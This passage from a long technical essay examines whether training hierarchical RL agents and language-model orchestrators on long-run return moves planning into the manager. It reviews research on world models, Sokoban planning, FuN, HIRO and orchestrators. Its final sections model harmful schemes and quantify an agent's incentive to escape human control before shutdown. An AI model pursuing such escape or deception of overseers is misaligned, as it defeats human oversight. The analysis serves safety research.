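The boundary matters because TekhneMakre's version of the training sense concerns reward in future episodes. By that measure, a manager that earns its return one delivery at a time is myopic too, since training never rewards it for making today's delivery worse to help tomorrow's. Two people could therefore disagree about whether a manager is myopic if one is thinking of subgoals and the other of episodes.

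The table manager shows that a system can be far-sighted in behaviour but myopic in thought, which TekhneMakre thought would be very unnatural. The combination gets much harder to achieve as the world becomes more varied. If 12 aisles can each be open or blocked, the table would need 4,096 entries for every waypoint, one for each pattern of aisles. TekhneMakre's rule of thumb therefore fits managers in changing surroundings better than managers that repeat a single task.

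*Open Problems with Myopia* draws a related distinction between myopic training and myopic cognition. It uses "reward" for what the training environment gives an agent and "utility" for what the agent is internally trying to maximise. Myopic training needn't produce myopic cognition, and the table manager shows that far-sighted training needn't produce far-sighted cognition either.

The essay also notes that any sequence of actions fits some myopic utility function. One could describe the search manager as wanting only to issue "west" now, "west" again ten steps later, and so on. Its past orders can't refute that description. Observers learn more by changing something, making sure information about the change reaches the manager, and looking at the first order it gives afterward.

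### What a far-sighted agent has to know about its world

Even this test relies on observing one manager at a time. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask whether any sufficiently capable agent, however it was built, must have learned a model of its environment. They define a world model as an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, the chances that an action taken in one state leads to another.

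Their Theorem 1 makes several assumptions about the environment. It has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its rules don't change over time, the agent can see its full state, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent follows a fixed rule with no randomness, and it accepts goals as input. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals to achieve in order, such as "fetch the parcel, then reach the bay", or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent must be competent at every goal up to that depth, with a success rate at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The theorem then states that the agent's choices alone determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

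|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

for n greater than 1. For an event with a true probability of 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.17 at a depth of 20, 0.11 at 50 and 0.03 at 500. Even an agent with a high failure rate must encode an accurate model if it keeps the same rate at great enough depth.

The proof extracts the model by giving the agent difficult choices. Suppose we want to know how often a sticky door opens when the agent pushes it. We give the agent two ways to succeed. It can turn left first and then see the door open at most k times in 100 pushes, or turn right first and then see it open more than k times. If the door opens 70% of the time, an ideal agent turns right when k is 50 and left when k is 90. It switches when k is close to 70, so we can estimate the probability from the switching point. An agent that chooses well across many values of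 k must have, in some form, the information that the door opens about 70% of the time.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents performed well on average but failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank as goal depth increased, at about the rate in the formula. A supervisor could in principle use such a method to check what a capable agent knows.

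Theorem 2 covers the opposite case, an agent that is optimal only for goals it must achieve immediately after its first action. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can extract even a partial estimate of the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices. An agent that is myopic in this sense can therefore act optimally without having learned a world model.

These results are hard to apply to managers and workers. Depth counts subgoals, not time steps, so "reach the next waypoint" has a depth of 1 even if the walk takes 10 steps. At that depth, the bound in Theorem 1 is trivial. Theorem 2 doesn't cover the worker either, because the worker has 10 steps to reach its target instead of one. Neither theorem settles whether a waypoint worker has to know how its world works.

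A manager could meet the conditions of Theorem 1. If the worker is frozen, each order keeps the same effect, as the theorem requires. The recovered model would then describe where the robot ends up after an order such as "go to the charger". But the manager would have to accept many different goals. Richens and colleagues say that fully recovering the transition probabilities requires knowing the policy for multiple goals. The theorem doesn't apply to a manager that only ever delivers parcels to one bay, which has only one goal, and a table of stored orders is enough for that job. The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other. This can fail in the warehouse, where a robot with a flat battery may be unable to leave that state.

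Even where the theorem applies, it proves only that the information is present. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't show that the agent uses its model for planning or any other particular purpose. The theorem sets no conditions on how the agent works inside, so an enormous table with an entry for every combination of goal and situation would satisfy it without doing any search. The theorem can therefore show that a general manager has the information for planning, but premise 5 also requires that the manager use it.

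A follow-up paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), relaxes some of the assumptions. It extends the result to agents that act partly at random, if δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between the two offers would always achieve at least half of the best success rate, even though its choices would reveal nothing about the door. Cifuentes also shows that for agents that don't randomise, much simpler goals are enough, each offering a choice between just two sequences.

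The extension to agents that can't see the full state is of limited use for managers. A manager in a feudal system often gets only a coarse view of the world. Cifuentes proves that the result still holds for such an agent if its goals refer to the true state of the world, so that it can succeed without knowing it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. The proof also assumes no penalty for taking a long time. Cifuentes warns that adding one might make the result false, and a manager with a discount factor below 1 has such a penalty.

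### Plans inside a Sokoban player

The most direct evidence that training for return can produce planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make a level unsolvable. The agents in these experiments are model-free, meaning that nobody gave them an explicit model of the game or a planning algorithm. They use a recurrent network called a DRC, which carries information from one move to the next and runs several rounds of computation before each move.

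In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They looked for plans using linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted whether the agent would next step onto it and from which direction. Another predicted whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. These probes were far more accurate than probes given only the board, so the network had already worked out much of what it was going to do.

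Bush and colleagues then watched the plans develop. They found that the network extended routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time. In some levels it seemed to start with an obvious route, then switch to a longer one because the first was impossible. When they held the agent still for the first five steps, its plans became steadily more accurate. They also report examples of the network adapting its plans in levels where walls appear and disappear, which is similar to the pallet test.

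To check that the plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They then altered its internal activity to mark the short route as unused and to suggest the first step of the long one. They counted an intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

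| Where they intervened | Walking route changed | Same, with random probes | Box route changed | Same, with random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Layer 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Layer 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The plans also emerged during training at about the time when the agent started to benefit from extra thinking time.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports similar tests on a DRC using standard hard levels, where greedy play fails. A probe for box movements predicted over 90% of moves 50 steps ahead. Changing the activations the probe read redirected a box as intended in 49% of cases. The rate rose to 82% when the researchers counted a change to any of the three other directions that didn't immediately ruin the level.

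The agent also sometimes walks in a circle before touching any box, even though every step lowers its reward by 0.1. The network's plan improved faster during these circles than at other times, and forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. The agent seems to have learned to accept a small immediate penalty for a better chance of finishing the level later.

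Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from a search, which generates several plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and picks the best. They found strong evidence of plans, but no sign that the network computed a value for each candidate plan. The thinking time a level needed also didn't track how much work a standard search algorithm had to do on it. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in this explicit sense.

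Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, that some parts of the network's memory, called channels, each represent one direction of movement. High activity at a square in a "right" channel means a box there will go right. Wiping the contents of the 59 channels that carry plans cut the rate of solved levels by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. The weights that link the channels encode how each move changes position, which amounts to part of a learned model of the game. These weights extend a route one square at a time until it meets an obstacle. A negative signal then travels back along the route and erases its last few steps, so another route can take over. Where two routes conflict, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other.

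This agent counts as a planner because it represents pushes before making them, drops routes that its partial model of the game marks as blocked, and acts differently when somebody edits the representation. It may never compare complete plans by their expected return, but consequentialist planning doesn't require that. Training on return alone can therefore produce this kind of planning, so premise 5 is at least sometimes true.

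It is harder to say how often this is true of managers. A DRC is a flat agent that picks single moves, although a manager with a frozen worker faces the same kind of decision problem, with subgoals in place of moves. Sokoban also favours planning more than many tasks do. The training set contains 900,000 different levels, and by the reasoning of Hubinger and colleagues, stored responses should do worst when levels vary that much. Mistakes are often permanent, and the network's grid-shaped memory matches the board square for square. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in another game and another type of network, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

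### Habits at the top

Psychologists similarly distinguish goal-directed choices, which depend on what a person expects to follow from them, from habitual choices, which depend on how well the same choice has turned out before. The search manager's choices are roughly goal-directed, and the value manager's are roughly habitual.

A planned choice can direct habitual ones, or the other way round. Suppose a driver expects to need medicine tonight, decides to go to the chemist's, and then makes the usual turns out of habit, without thinking about them. The relocation claim describes the same arrangement, with the manager planning and the workers acting without looking ahead.

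Suppose another driver goes to the same café every Saturday because past visits went well, without considering what this visit will be like. When a road is closed, he uses a map to plan a new route. He chose the goal by habit and planned only how to reach it.

Dividing a system into levels therefore doesn't determine which level plans. In a system that followed the café-goer's pattern, the manager would choose goals by stored value and the workers would plan how to reach them. Making those workers myopic would remove planning from the system, and the manager would still choose goals by habit.

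## What trained hierarchies show about where foresight sits

Splitting a system into levels doesn't settle which level plans, so answering the question takes experiments. One approach is to lengthen only the manager's horizon and see whether the system gets better at tasks with delayed rewards. If it does, at least some of its foresight, meaning its sensitivity to distant outcomes, comes from the manager. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) reports this comparison on Atari games. Its agent, FuN, is old by the field's standards, but its two levels have separate discount factors, which makes the comparison possible.

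### A manager that learns directions

FuN is a neural-network version of the 1993 feudal scheme. Its manager summarises the game screen as a latent state, a list of numbers that it learns to compute. Its subgoals are directions in the space of those states, so each one specifies a kind of change rather than a particular destination. To find out what the directions did, Vezhnevets and colleagues recorded some of them in the submarine game Seaquest, then gave the worker a single one for a whole episode. One made the submarine surface for air.

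The manager learns from the game's score alone. Its update rule is

Δg = (R − V) · ∇cos(s′ − s, g)

Here g is the direction the manager issued in state s, and s′ is the latent state c = 10 steps later. The cosine is 1 if the state moved exactly in the direction g and −1 if it moved the opposite way. R is the discounted return that followed, and V is the manager's estimate of that return. The update turns g towards the direction the state actually moved if the return exceeded the estimate, and away from it if the return fell short. Over many games, the manager learns which changes in state tend to come before high returns.

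The worker's actions don't appear in this rule. Vezhnevets and colleagues assume that the worker moves roughly as requested, so the manager can treat the whole movement as its own action, as in the manager's value equation. No gradient, the signal used to adjust a network's weights during training, passes from the worker to the manager. If one did, the directions could lose their meaning as subgoals.

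The worker chooses the joystick moves and earns an extra reward for moving in the directions the manager has recently issued. Dayan and Hinton hid the task's reward from their workers, but FuN's worker also earns the game's score. It learns to maximise R + αRᴵ, where R is the return from the game's score, Rᴵ is the return from the extra reward, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The manager issues a new direction at every step, and the worker follows the sum of the recent ones. The 10 steps are therefore the horizon of each direction, and FuN has no decision interval in the usual sense.

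### Changing only the manager's discount factor

In most of the Atari runs, the worker's discount factor was 0.95 (a horizon of about 20 steps), and the manager's was either 0.95 or 0.99 (about 100 steps). For comparison, Vezhnevets and colleagues trained flat agents of about the same size at both discount factors, using an LSTM, a standard network with memory.

| Game | Result |
|---|---|
| Ms. Pacman, Amidar, Gravitar | FuN with a manager at 0.99 clearly beat every other agent |
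| Frostbite | FuN with a manager at 0.95 did best, by a factor of seven |
| Enduro | Every flat agent failed completely |
| Hero, Space Invaders | All agents did about equally well |
| Seaquest, Breakout | The flat agent at 0.95 did best |
| Alien | The discount factor made little difference, and the flat agent beat FuN |

In Ms. Pacman, Amidar and Gravitar, which are known to require long-term reasoning, lengthening the manager's horizon raised the score even though the worker's horizon stayed at about 20 steps. This is expected if long-range planning moves to the manager. Similarly, changing the manager's discount factor in the corridor example reversed the system's choice.

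In other games a longer horizon didn't help. Vezhnevets and colleagues conclude that Seaquest and Breakout reward an agent for pursuing immediate points, so foresight has little to add. Frostbite is harder to explain, because they say it needs long-term credit assignment, yet the manager with the shorter horizon did much better. This may be because a return covering 100 steps depends on many more events than one covering 20, which makes it noisier and harder to learn from. A higher discount factor makes distant rewards count for more in the manager's training, but it doesn't ensure that the manager learns how to get them.

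The learning curves average the best five of 100 runs with randomly chosen settings, so they show what each design can achieve after a lot of tuning. A typical run may perform differently.

Vezhnevets and colleagues used longer horizons for Montezuma's Revenge, a game with deadly traps and very few rewards. The worker's discount factor was 0.99 and the manager's was 0.999, a horizon of about 1,000 steps. FuN solved the first room, which means taking a key and opening a door, within 200 million training steps, then visited several other rooms and scored up to 2,600 points. The flat agent, with a discount factor of 0.99, needed more than 300 million steps to solve the first room and made no further progress until about 900 million. FuN's subgoals in that room clustered around useful waypoints, including a ladder and the key, which earlier researchers had chosen by hand. This comparison is weaker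 evidence about where the foresight came from than the other Atari runs, because the two agents differed in both architecture and horizon.

### What the worker contributed

FuN's worker was less myopic than the relocation argument requires. It received the game's score as a reward with a horizon of about 20 steps, twice the span that each of the manager's directions covers. A reward 20 steps away still had 36% of its weight for the worker, so the worker could learn some foresight of its own. The worker also shared the network's first layers, which process the screen, with the manager, so the manager's long-run return may have affected the worker's input.

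Vezhnevets and colleagues also trained a purely feudal version, whose worker earned only the reward for following directions. It scored lower than the full FuN but higher than the other variants in the comparison, whose managers learned from the worker's gradients, learned from a more standard update rule, or set absolute destinations instead of directions. The full FuN may have scored higher because its worker supplies foresight that the manager lacks. Or its worker may have learned fine timing from the task's reward, such as when to dodge an enemy, which a 10-step direction can't convey.

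The purely feudal version is the more useful of the two for judging whether long-range planning moves to the manager. Its worker never received the score, so it had no reason to prefer a high-scoring move unless the manager's directions favoured it. The system still learned to play to some degree, so a manager's directions can be enough to guide such a worker.

In Gravitar and Amidar, runs with a high weight α, which rewarded the worker more for following the manager, clearly tended to score better. In other games the best value was sometimes lower. Gravitar and Amidar are also two of the three games where the manager with the longer horizon did best. This would fit the idea that following the manager helps most when the manager has useful foresight, but two games are too few to establish the pattern.

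Some of FuN's success depended on engineering that has little to do with horizons. The parts of its manager's memory take turns updating, so each part keeps information for longer. Performance collapsed when an ordinary LSTM replaced this memory. The memory alone doesn't explain FuN's success, since a flat agent generally did worse with it than with an ordinary LSTM. Shortening the reach of each direction from 10 steps to one also lowered scores, but by less than the other changes. Even then, the manager could evidently learn something useful from long-run return.

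These experiments support premise 4, that the manager learns from long-run return, and show that what it learns affects behaviour. They don't test premise 5, because a manager that only stored good directions would get the same score as one that predicted where they led.

### Two ways for options to collapse

FuN's designers trained the two levels separately partly because options tend to collapse when both levels learn from the task's return. Vezhnevets and colleagues describe two forms of this collapse in options learned jointly with the policy that selects them. Either a single option solves the whole task, or the top level switches options at every step, controlling the behaviour step by step. Researchers usually add terms to the training objective to keep several options in use, each for a reasonable length of time.

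In the warehouse, if the hierarchy collapsed to a single option, the worker would have learned the entire delivery and the manager would always issue the same order. The foresight would be in the worker, so shortening the manager's horizon would change nothing. If the manager instead switched options at every step, it would in effect be choosing each wheel movement itself, which would make it a flat agent with an extra layer beneath it. The worker would then need no foresight.

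Training on return alone does not discourage either outcome. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* that when an agent sees the full state of a Markov decision process, a flat policy that decides at every step can be optimal. A collapsed hierarchy can therefore achieve as high a return as one that divides the work.

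Where the foresight sits depends on which reward each part is trained on. A single option can take over only if it learns from the task's return, which violates premise 2. A worker rewarded only for reaching waypoints can't take over the delivery unless the manager can issue an order as broad as "deliver the parcel" and allow enough time for it. Engineers can check for collapse by recording how often the manager's orders change. They can also replace some of the orders, and if the robot still ends up in the same place, the manager isn't directing it.

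### Why hierarchies learn faster

Nachum and colleagues studied why hierarchies do so much better than flat agents on some tasks. They used a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk through a maze, push a block to a target, do both at once, or shove an obstacle aside to reach its destination. In HIRO, the best-performing hierarchy, the manager set a target position every 10 steps and the worker earned more reward the closer it got. Three hierarchical methods did well on these tasks, while flat agents made almost no progress.

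They tested four explanations.

| Proposed benefit | How they tested it | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's training covers several steps at a time, so news of a reward reaches earlier decisions faster | Varied the interval used in training, separately from the interval used in exploring | Helps, but flat agents get the same benefit by adding up rewards over a few steps |
| Each order lasts several steps, so exploration covers more ground | Varied the interval used in exploring | Helps, with or without a hierarchy |
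| Positions are easier to learn about than joint movements | Trained a flat agent on the hierarchy's experience | Negligible |
| Trying out random positions is a better way to explore than trying out random joint movements | Built flat agents that explore by pursuing random positions | Helps, with or without a hierarchy |

To separate learning from exploring, Nachum and colleagues trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside the hierarchy, taking 70% of its training data from its own experience and 30% from the hierarchy's. When the shadow agent also added up rewards over three steps at a time, it did about as well as the hierarchy on every task except the plain maze, where it was slightly worse. Flat agents that added up rewards but trained only on their own experience made no progress.

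They then removed the hierarchy altogether. One method, Explore & Exploit, alternates between two flat agents. One agent learns to reach randomly chosen positions, and the other uses the experience both collect to learn to earn the task's reward. Another method, Switching Ensemble, trains five flat agents on the task's reward and periodically picks one at random to control the robot. Each method matched the hierarchy on three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit fell short on the task that combined the maze and the block, and Switching Ensemble fell short on the one with the obstacle. Nachum and colleagues conclude that most of the hierarchy's advantage on these tasks came from better exploration.

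The relocation claim is about which part of a finished system responds to distant outcomes, whereas Nachum and colleagues studied how a system learns in the first place. The claim can therefore hold even if a flat agent can learn the same behaviour. On the obstacle task, the shadow agent had no manager to tell it to deal with the obstacle before heading for its destination, so it had to learn this from the task's reward. In Explore & Exploit, the agent that chases random positions needs no foresight, because the other agent learns what leads to reward. Across these designs, foresight develops in whichever part learns from the task's return, as the conservation principle from the 2021 thread would suggest.

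The result weakens one kind of evidence for the claim. When a hierarchy beats a flat agent on a long task, that doesn't show that its manager plans well, because random orders can account for much of the advantage during training. FuN's manager occasionally issues a random direction to encourage exploration, which may account for some of FuN's lead over the flat agents. The comparison between two FuN agents that differ only in the manager's discount factor is more reliable because both explore by the same method, although a different discount factor can still lead an agent to different places.

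In ordinary HIRO training, the worker's estimate of its future reward includes rewards for subgoals it hasn't received yet. Nachum and colleagues removed those rewards from the estimate by training the worker as if its current subgoal were permanent, and performance barely changed. The worker therefore didn't need to anticipate later subgoals on these tasks. Nachum and colleagues also found that separate networks for the manager and worker, which help keep the worker short-sighted, worked better than a single network with two outputs.

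The study covers one robot, four tasks and a few designs. Nachum and colleagues say that hierarchy may have other benefits elsewhere, for example when an agent can reuse its skills on new tasks.

### One language model in both roles

Many recent hierarchies use language models at both levels, and some use a single model for both. *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to act as planner and executor. At every turn, the model writes whether to keep or switch its subgoal, then the subgoal in words, then an action. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, one such model took "find and cool a cup" as its subgoal, kept it while searching three countertops, and switched to a new subgoal after picking up a cup.

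The planner learns from the return for the whole task, counted in segments that each last as long as one subgoal. The executor also learns from what happens later. In its simplest form, the credit for an action taken in state s under subgoal o is

rewards until the next switch + γᵏ · V_high(s′) − V_low(s, o)

where k is the number of turns until the next switch and s′ is the state at that point. V_high(s′) is the expected return from there to the end of the task, when the model is about to choose a new subgoal. V_low(s, o) is what the model expected before it acted. An executor told to find a cup can therefore learn to prefer one near the sink, if washing comes next, even though the subgoal doesn't mention washing. This is the foresight that Yan and Lipton kept out of their workers by paying a large bonus for reaching the subgoal.

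HiPER therefore violates premise 2. The two roles also share all of their weights, and training updates all of them. The foresight belongs to the network as a whole, even if one calls the part that writes the subgoals the manager. Replacing a subgoal with an unhelpful one and observing the next few actions would give some idea of how much the executor relies on the plan.

With the same prompt, a model with 1.5 billion parameters completed 2.9% of ALFWorld tasks before training and 95.3% afterwards. Training improved the executor as well as the planner, and the untrained model may have had trouble following the required format, so not all of the gain came from better planning. Peng and colleagues also trained models with the same prompt using standard methods that don't give the two levels separate credit. The widely used PPO reached 81.3%, and the more recent GiGPO reached 91.1%. Most of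 the improvement therefore didn't depend on separate credit for planning and execution.

In HiPER, too, the division between planner and executor depended partly on a penalty that the designers added to the reward. Peng and colleagues credit outcome-only rewards with producing meaningful planning, and observe that the model neither switched subgoals at every turn nor stuck to one. But they also gave the model a small penalty on every turn that it kept its subgoal, partly to stop it from using one subgoal for a whole episode, which would be the language-model version of collapsing to a single option. Without the penalty, success fell to 76.6%, below PPO's result with the same prompt. With penalties between 0.1 and 0.5 per turn, against a reward of 10 for finishing the task, success stayed above 90%.

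### Orchestrators over frozen workers

Training only the manager gives a cleaner test. If the workers' weights stay fixed, any improvement over the same system before training must come from changes in the manager. In language-model systems, the manager is usually called an orchestrator and the workers are called executors or sub-agents. Zhang's May 2026 survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, describes a trained orchestrator with frozen sub-agents as the most common arrangement and the one that takes the fewest resources to train. This arrangement also avoids the instability that can arise when all the agents learn at once.

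The largest example in the survey is PARL, the method the company Moonshot used to train the "agent swarm" in its Kimi K2.5 model. The orchestrator can create up to 100 sub-agents and coordinate up to 1,500 steps. In the first stage of training, the sub-agents are frozen. According to Zhang, the orchestrator's reward is

r = r_perf + λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish

The first term rewards success on the task, the second rewards finishing faster than a single agent would, and the third rewards making sure that the sub-agents complete their work.

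The two extra terms deal with opposite problems. Without a reward for parallel work, an orchestrator may do the whole job itself and never create sub-agents, which Zhang calls serial collapse. If it is given that reward, it may create sub-agents that do nothing useful. Moonshot reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so by the end the orchestrator learns only from the task's outcome. A manager trained this way fits premise 4 closely. But the company has published too little about its data, its optimizer and the effect of each component for others to reproduce the method, so it is hard to judge how much training improved the orchestrator.

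Zhang reports that an orchestrator can also send nearly everything to one slightly better sub-agent. This resembles the collapse to a single option, except that a frozen sub-agent can't learn the task from the orchestrator's reward, so any foresight it contributes comes from its earlier training.

Zhang also explains why it is hard to give an orchestrator accurate credit. If it creates a sub-agent and the task succeeds, the success doesn't show whether the sub-agent helped, because nobody saw what would have happened without it. *E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) deals with a version of this problem by trying different decisions from the same point in a task. Its orchestrator works towards one milestone at a time. For each milestone, it writes a plan of subtasks and assigns them to executors. During training, the method goes back to a milestone or plan, generates an alternative, and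 runs the rest of the task again.

Liu and colleagues update only the orchestrator and treat the frozen executors as part of its environment, so it faces the same decision problem as the warehouse manager with a fixed worker. They reward each decision for later success, low cost and a valid plan. The success reward depends on how many of the runs that continue from a decision end in a correct answer. It equals the probability that the decision's true success rate is higher than that of a decision with no successes in the same number of runs, starting from no prior view about either rate. For a decision followed by four runs, the success reward is as follows.

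| Successful runs out of 4 | Reward for success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.996 |

A milestone can therefore receive a high reward without achieving anything by itself, as long as the work that follows it tends to succeed. Training selects milestones for their distant effects, as premise 4 describes.

On seven benchmarks covering mathematics, simulated physical tasks and online research, E3-Orch beat the strongest competing systems by 0.7 to 3.8 points. Because this result compares different designs, it doesn't measure how much the orchestrator gained from training. Even a before-and-after comparison wouldn't show what the orchestrator had learned. It might have learned to foresee which milestones lead to success, or to write clearer instructions, choose better executors or produce fewer invalid plans. The learned policy worked with executors that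 Liu and colleagues introduced only after training, so its skill was not tied to one set of workers.

E3-Orch also writes explicit plans, but these don't settle premise 5 because each one covers only the current milestone. A plan shows how the orchestrator will try to reach that milestone, but it may leave out why the orchestrator chose it, including any predictions about what will happen afterwards.

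Orchestrators can also learn from feedback that arrives before the task ends. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) let a sub-agent pause when it runs into trouble and request a different subgoal, more tools or a larger budget. Training then checks whether one of the orchestrator's earlier decisions caused the problem. An unclear order counts as the orchestrator's mistake, but a change in the user's requirements halfway through does not. If the orchestrator was at fault, the method writes advice for improving the decision and trains the orchestrator to choose as the same model would after reading that advice. For small orchestrators, Feng and colleagues report an average 10% improvement in success over existing training methods. The feedback gives the orchestrator more information about the near-term effects of its orders, but training also uses the final reward,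 which still ties its choices to the outcome of the whole task.

The table compares the four language-model systems.

| System | What the manager learns from | What stays frozen | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiPER | Return for the whole task, with penalties for bad format and for keeping a subgoal | Nothing | From 2.9% to 95.3% on ALFWorld, with planner and executor both trained |
| Kimi's PARL | Task success, plus two temporary rewards for parallel work | Sub-agents, in the first stage | Too few details published to judge the effect of training |
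| E3-Orch | Later success, cost and validity of plans | All executors | 0.7 to 3.8 points over the strongest competing systems |
| Feng and colleagues' method | Final reward and feedback from sub-agents | Method updates the orchestrator's policy | For small orchestrators, 10% over other training methods |

None of these figures isolates what long-run training adds to a manager when the workers stay the same. Measuring that would take an experiment like the one on FuN, in which two orchestrators direct the same frozen workers and differ only in how far ahead their training reward extends.

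A frozen worker can also still reason far ahead using what it learned in earlier training, like the language model asked to draft a ten-year plan. In these systems, training the orchestrator can add to its foresight without removing any that the workers already have.

Other systems also train their workers on long-run outcomes. In Context-Folding, which Zhang also describes, a sub-agent's reward is roughly the reward for the main task, adjusted up or down by 0.2 depending on whether it kept to its assignment. This gives the sub-agent a strong incentive to improve the final result. For some widely used products, outsiders can't tell which arrangement applies. Zhang notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have described how Codex and Claude Code run several agents in parallel, but haven't disclosed whether they use reinforcement learning to train the coordination between agents.

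## Whether a slow decision clock limits the manager

A manager that makes a decision every 50 steps can't respond to a surprise, choose the exact moment for an action or correct a failing plan between decisions. Some harmful schemes need these abilities. Talking a guard out of checking a log requires reacting to each thing the guard says, and slipping through a security door requires moving while it is open. If the workers can only walk to waypoints, a system with a slow manager might be unable to carry out such schemes, however far ahead the manager's training reward extends.

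Suppose a door in the warehouse opens at unpredictable moments, about once every 50 steps, and stays open for 5 steps. The robot waits beside it, and the manager can send it through only if the door is open when a decision falls due. A manager that decides every 5 steps catches every opening, while one that decides every 50 steps finds the door open about 10% of the time. Over 20 decisions, the slower manager still has about an 88% chance of getting the robot through at least once, so repeated attempts can make up for bad timing when failures have no consequences. But a scheme that needs the timing to work three times in a row would succeed about once in a thousand tries, and the failures might alert somebody.

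### What it costs to act without looking

Research on action chunking has measured this kind of drawback. An action chunk is a sequence of actions that a policy picks all at once and carries out without checking the results. *DREAM-Chunk* (2026) points out that the later actions in a chunk rest on increasingly outdated information. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) reports that robots that learn by imitation often perform best when they carry out a moderate number of actions before looking again. They do worse with very long stretches because they react too slowly.

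Li, Park and Levine (2025), in *Decoupled Q-Chunking*, prove a limit on how much an agent loses by committing to h actions at a time. They compare two ways of running the best possible policy. In one, the agent looks at the world before every action. In the other, it replays the same actions in blind chunks. Let ε be the largest difference this makes to the probability of any outcome at any step within a chunk. If every reward is between 0 and 1, the best chunked policy falls short of the best policy overall by at most

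γε / [(1 − γ)(1 − (1 − ε)γ^h)]

With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. For chunks of 10 actions, the formula gives these limits:

| Effect of acting blind, ε | Largest possible loss, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 9.5 |
| 0.1 | 53 |

Li and colleagues also show that some environments reach the limit exactly. Commitment therefore doesn't reduce the return where events are fully predictable, but can halve it elsewhere. *Adaptive Q-Chunking for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this by varying the length of the commitment with the phase of the task. A robot arm moving through empty space can safely follow a long sequence.

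A manager with a competent worker usually loses less than this, because the worker observes its surroundings at every step, even when the manager doesn't. If a box falls in the robot's way, the worker can walk around it without a new order. The long interval between the manager's decisions hurts performance only when an event changes which subgoal is best or when the worker can't handle the event alone.

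### Three settings that are easy to confuse

People might call a manager "short-term" because it decides rarely, has short episodes or has a low discount factor. Only the last two reduce how far ahead outcomes count. The table shows the effect of changing one setting at a time in the corridor example, which has a reward of 1 five steps to the left and a reward of 10 sixty steps to the right.

| Setting | Value of going left | Value of going right | Manager's choice |
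|---|---|---|---|
| Interval of 10 steps, γ = 0.99 | 0.95 | 5.47 | right |
| Interval of 60 steps | 0.95 | 5.47 | right |
| Episode ends after 50 steps | 0.95 | 0 | left |
| γ = 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.018 | left |

With an interval of 60 steps, the manager makes one decision instead of six. The distant reward is worth the same as before, as long as the manager can set a waypoint 60 steps away and the worker can reach it.

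The corridor manager has about the same effective horizon as a flat agent with γ = 0.99, though its discount per decision can make it look short-sighted. It decides once every c = 10 steps, so its discount per decision is 0.99^10, or about 0.904. That gives a horizon of 1/(1 − 0.904), or about ten decisions, which take a hundred steps.

Designers can lengthen the manager's horizon by accident. If they apply a discount factor of 0.99 once per decision instead of once per step, a manager that decides every 10 steps (c = 10) has a horizon of 100 decisions, or 1,000 steps, rather than 100 steps. To work out a manager's horizon, a reader therefore needs to know whether the discount applies per decision or per step.

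*Reinforcement Learning with Anticipation* uses a slow clock without discounting. Its high-level component sets a new waypoint every K steps, and the system receives a penalty of 1 for every step until it reaches the goal. The value of a position is therefore minus the number of steps left, and a waypoint is good if passing through it adds nothing to the total distance. This test doesn't depend on K, so a larger K makes new waypoints less frequent but doesn't reduce the weight of a goal 1,000 steps away.

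A slow clock also gives people more time to shut the agent down, but it leaves the incentive to escape human control largely intact. In the earlier model of escape, people shut the agent down with a probability of 1% at each step until it escapes. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an escape cost of 10, escaping at once adds about 40 to the agent's return. If the manager has to wait 50 steps for its next decision, escaping then is worth only about 15 now, because people may shut the agent down first and later rewards count for less. But if the agent is still running when the decision comes, escaping is again worth about 40.

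### How many plans remain

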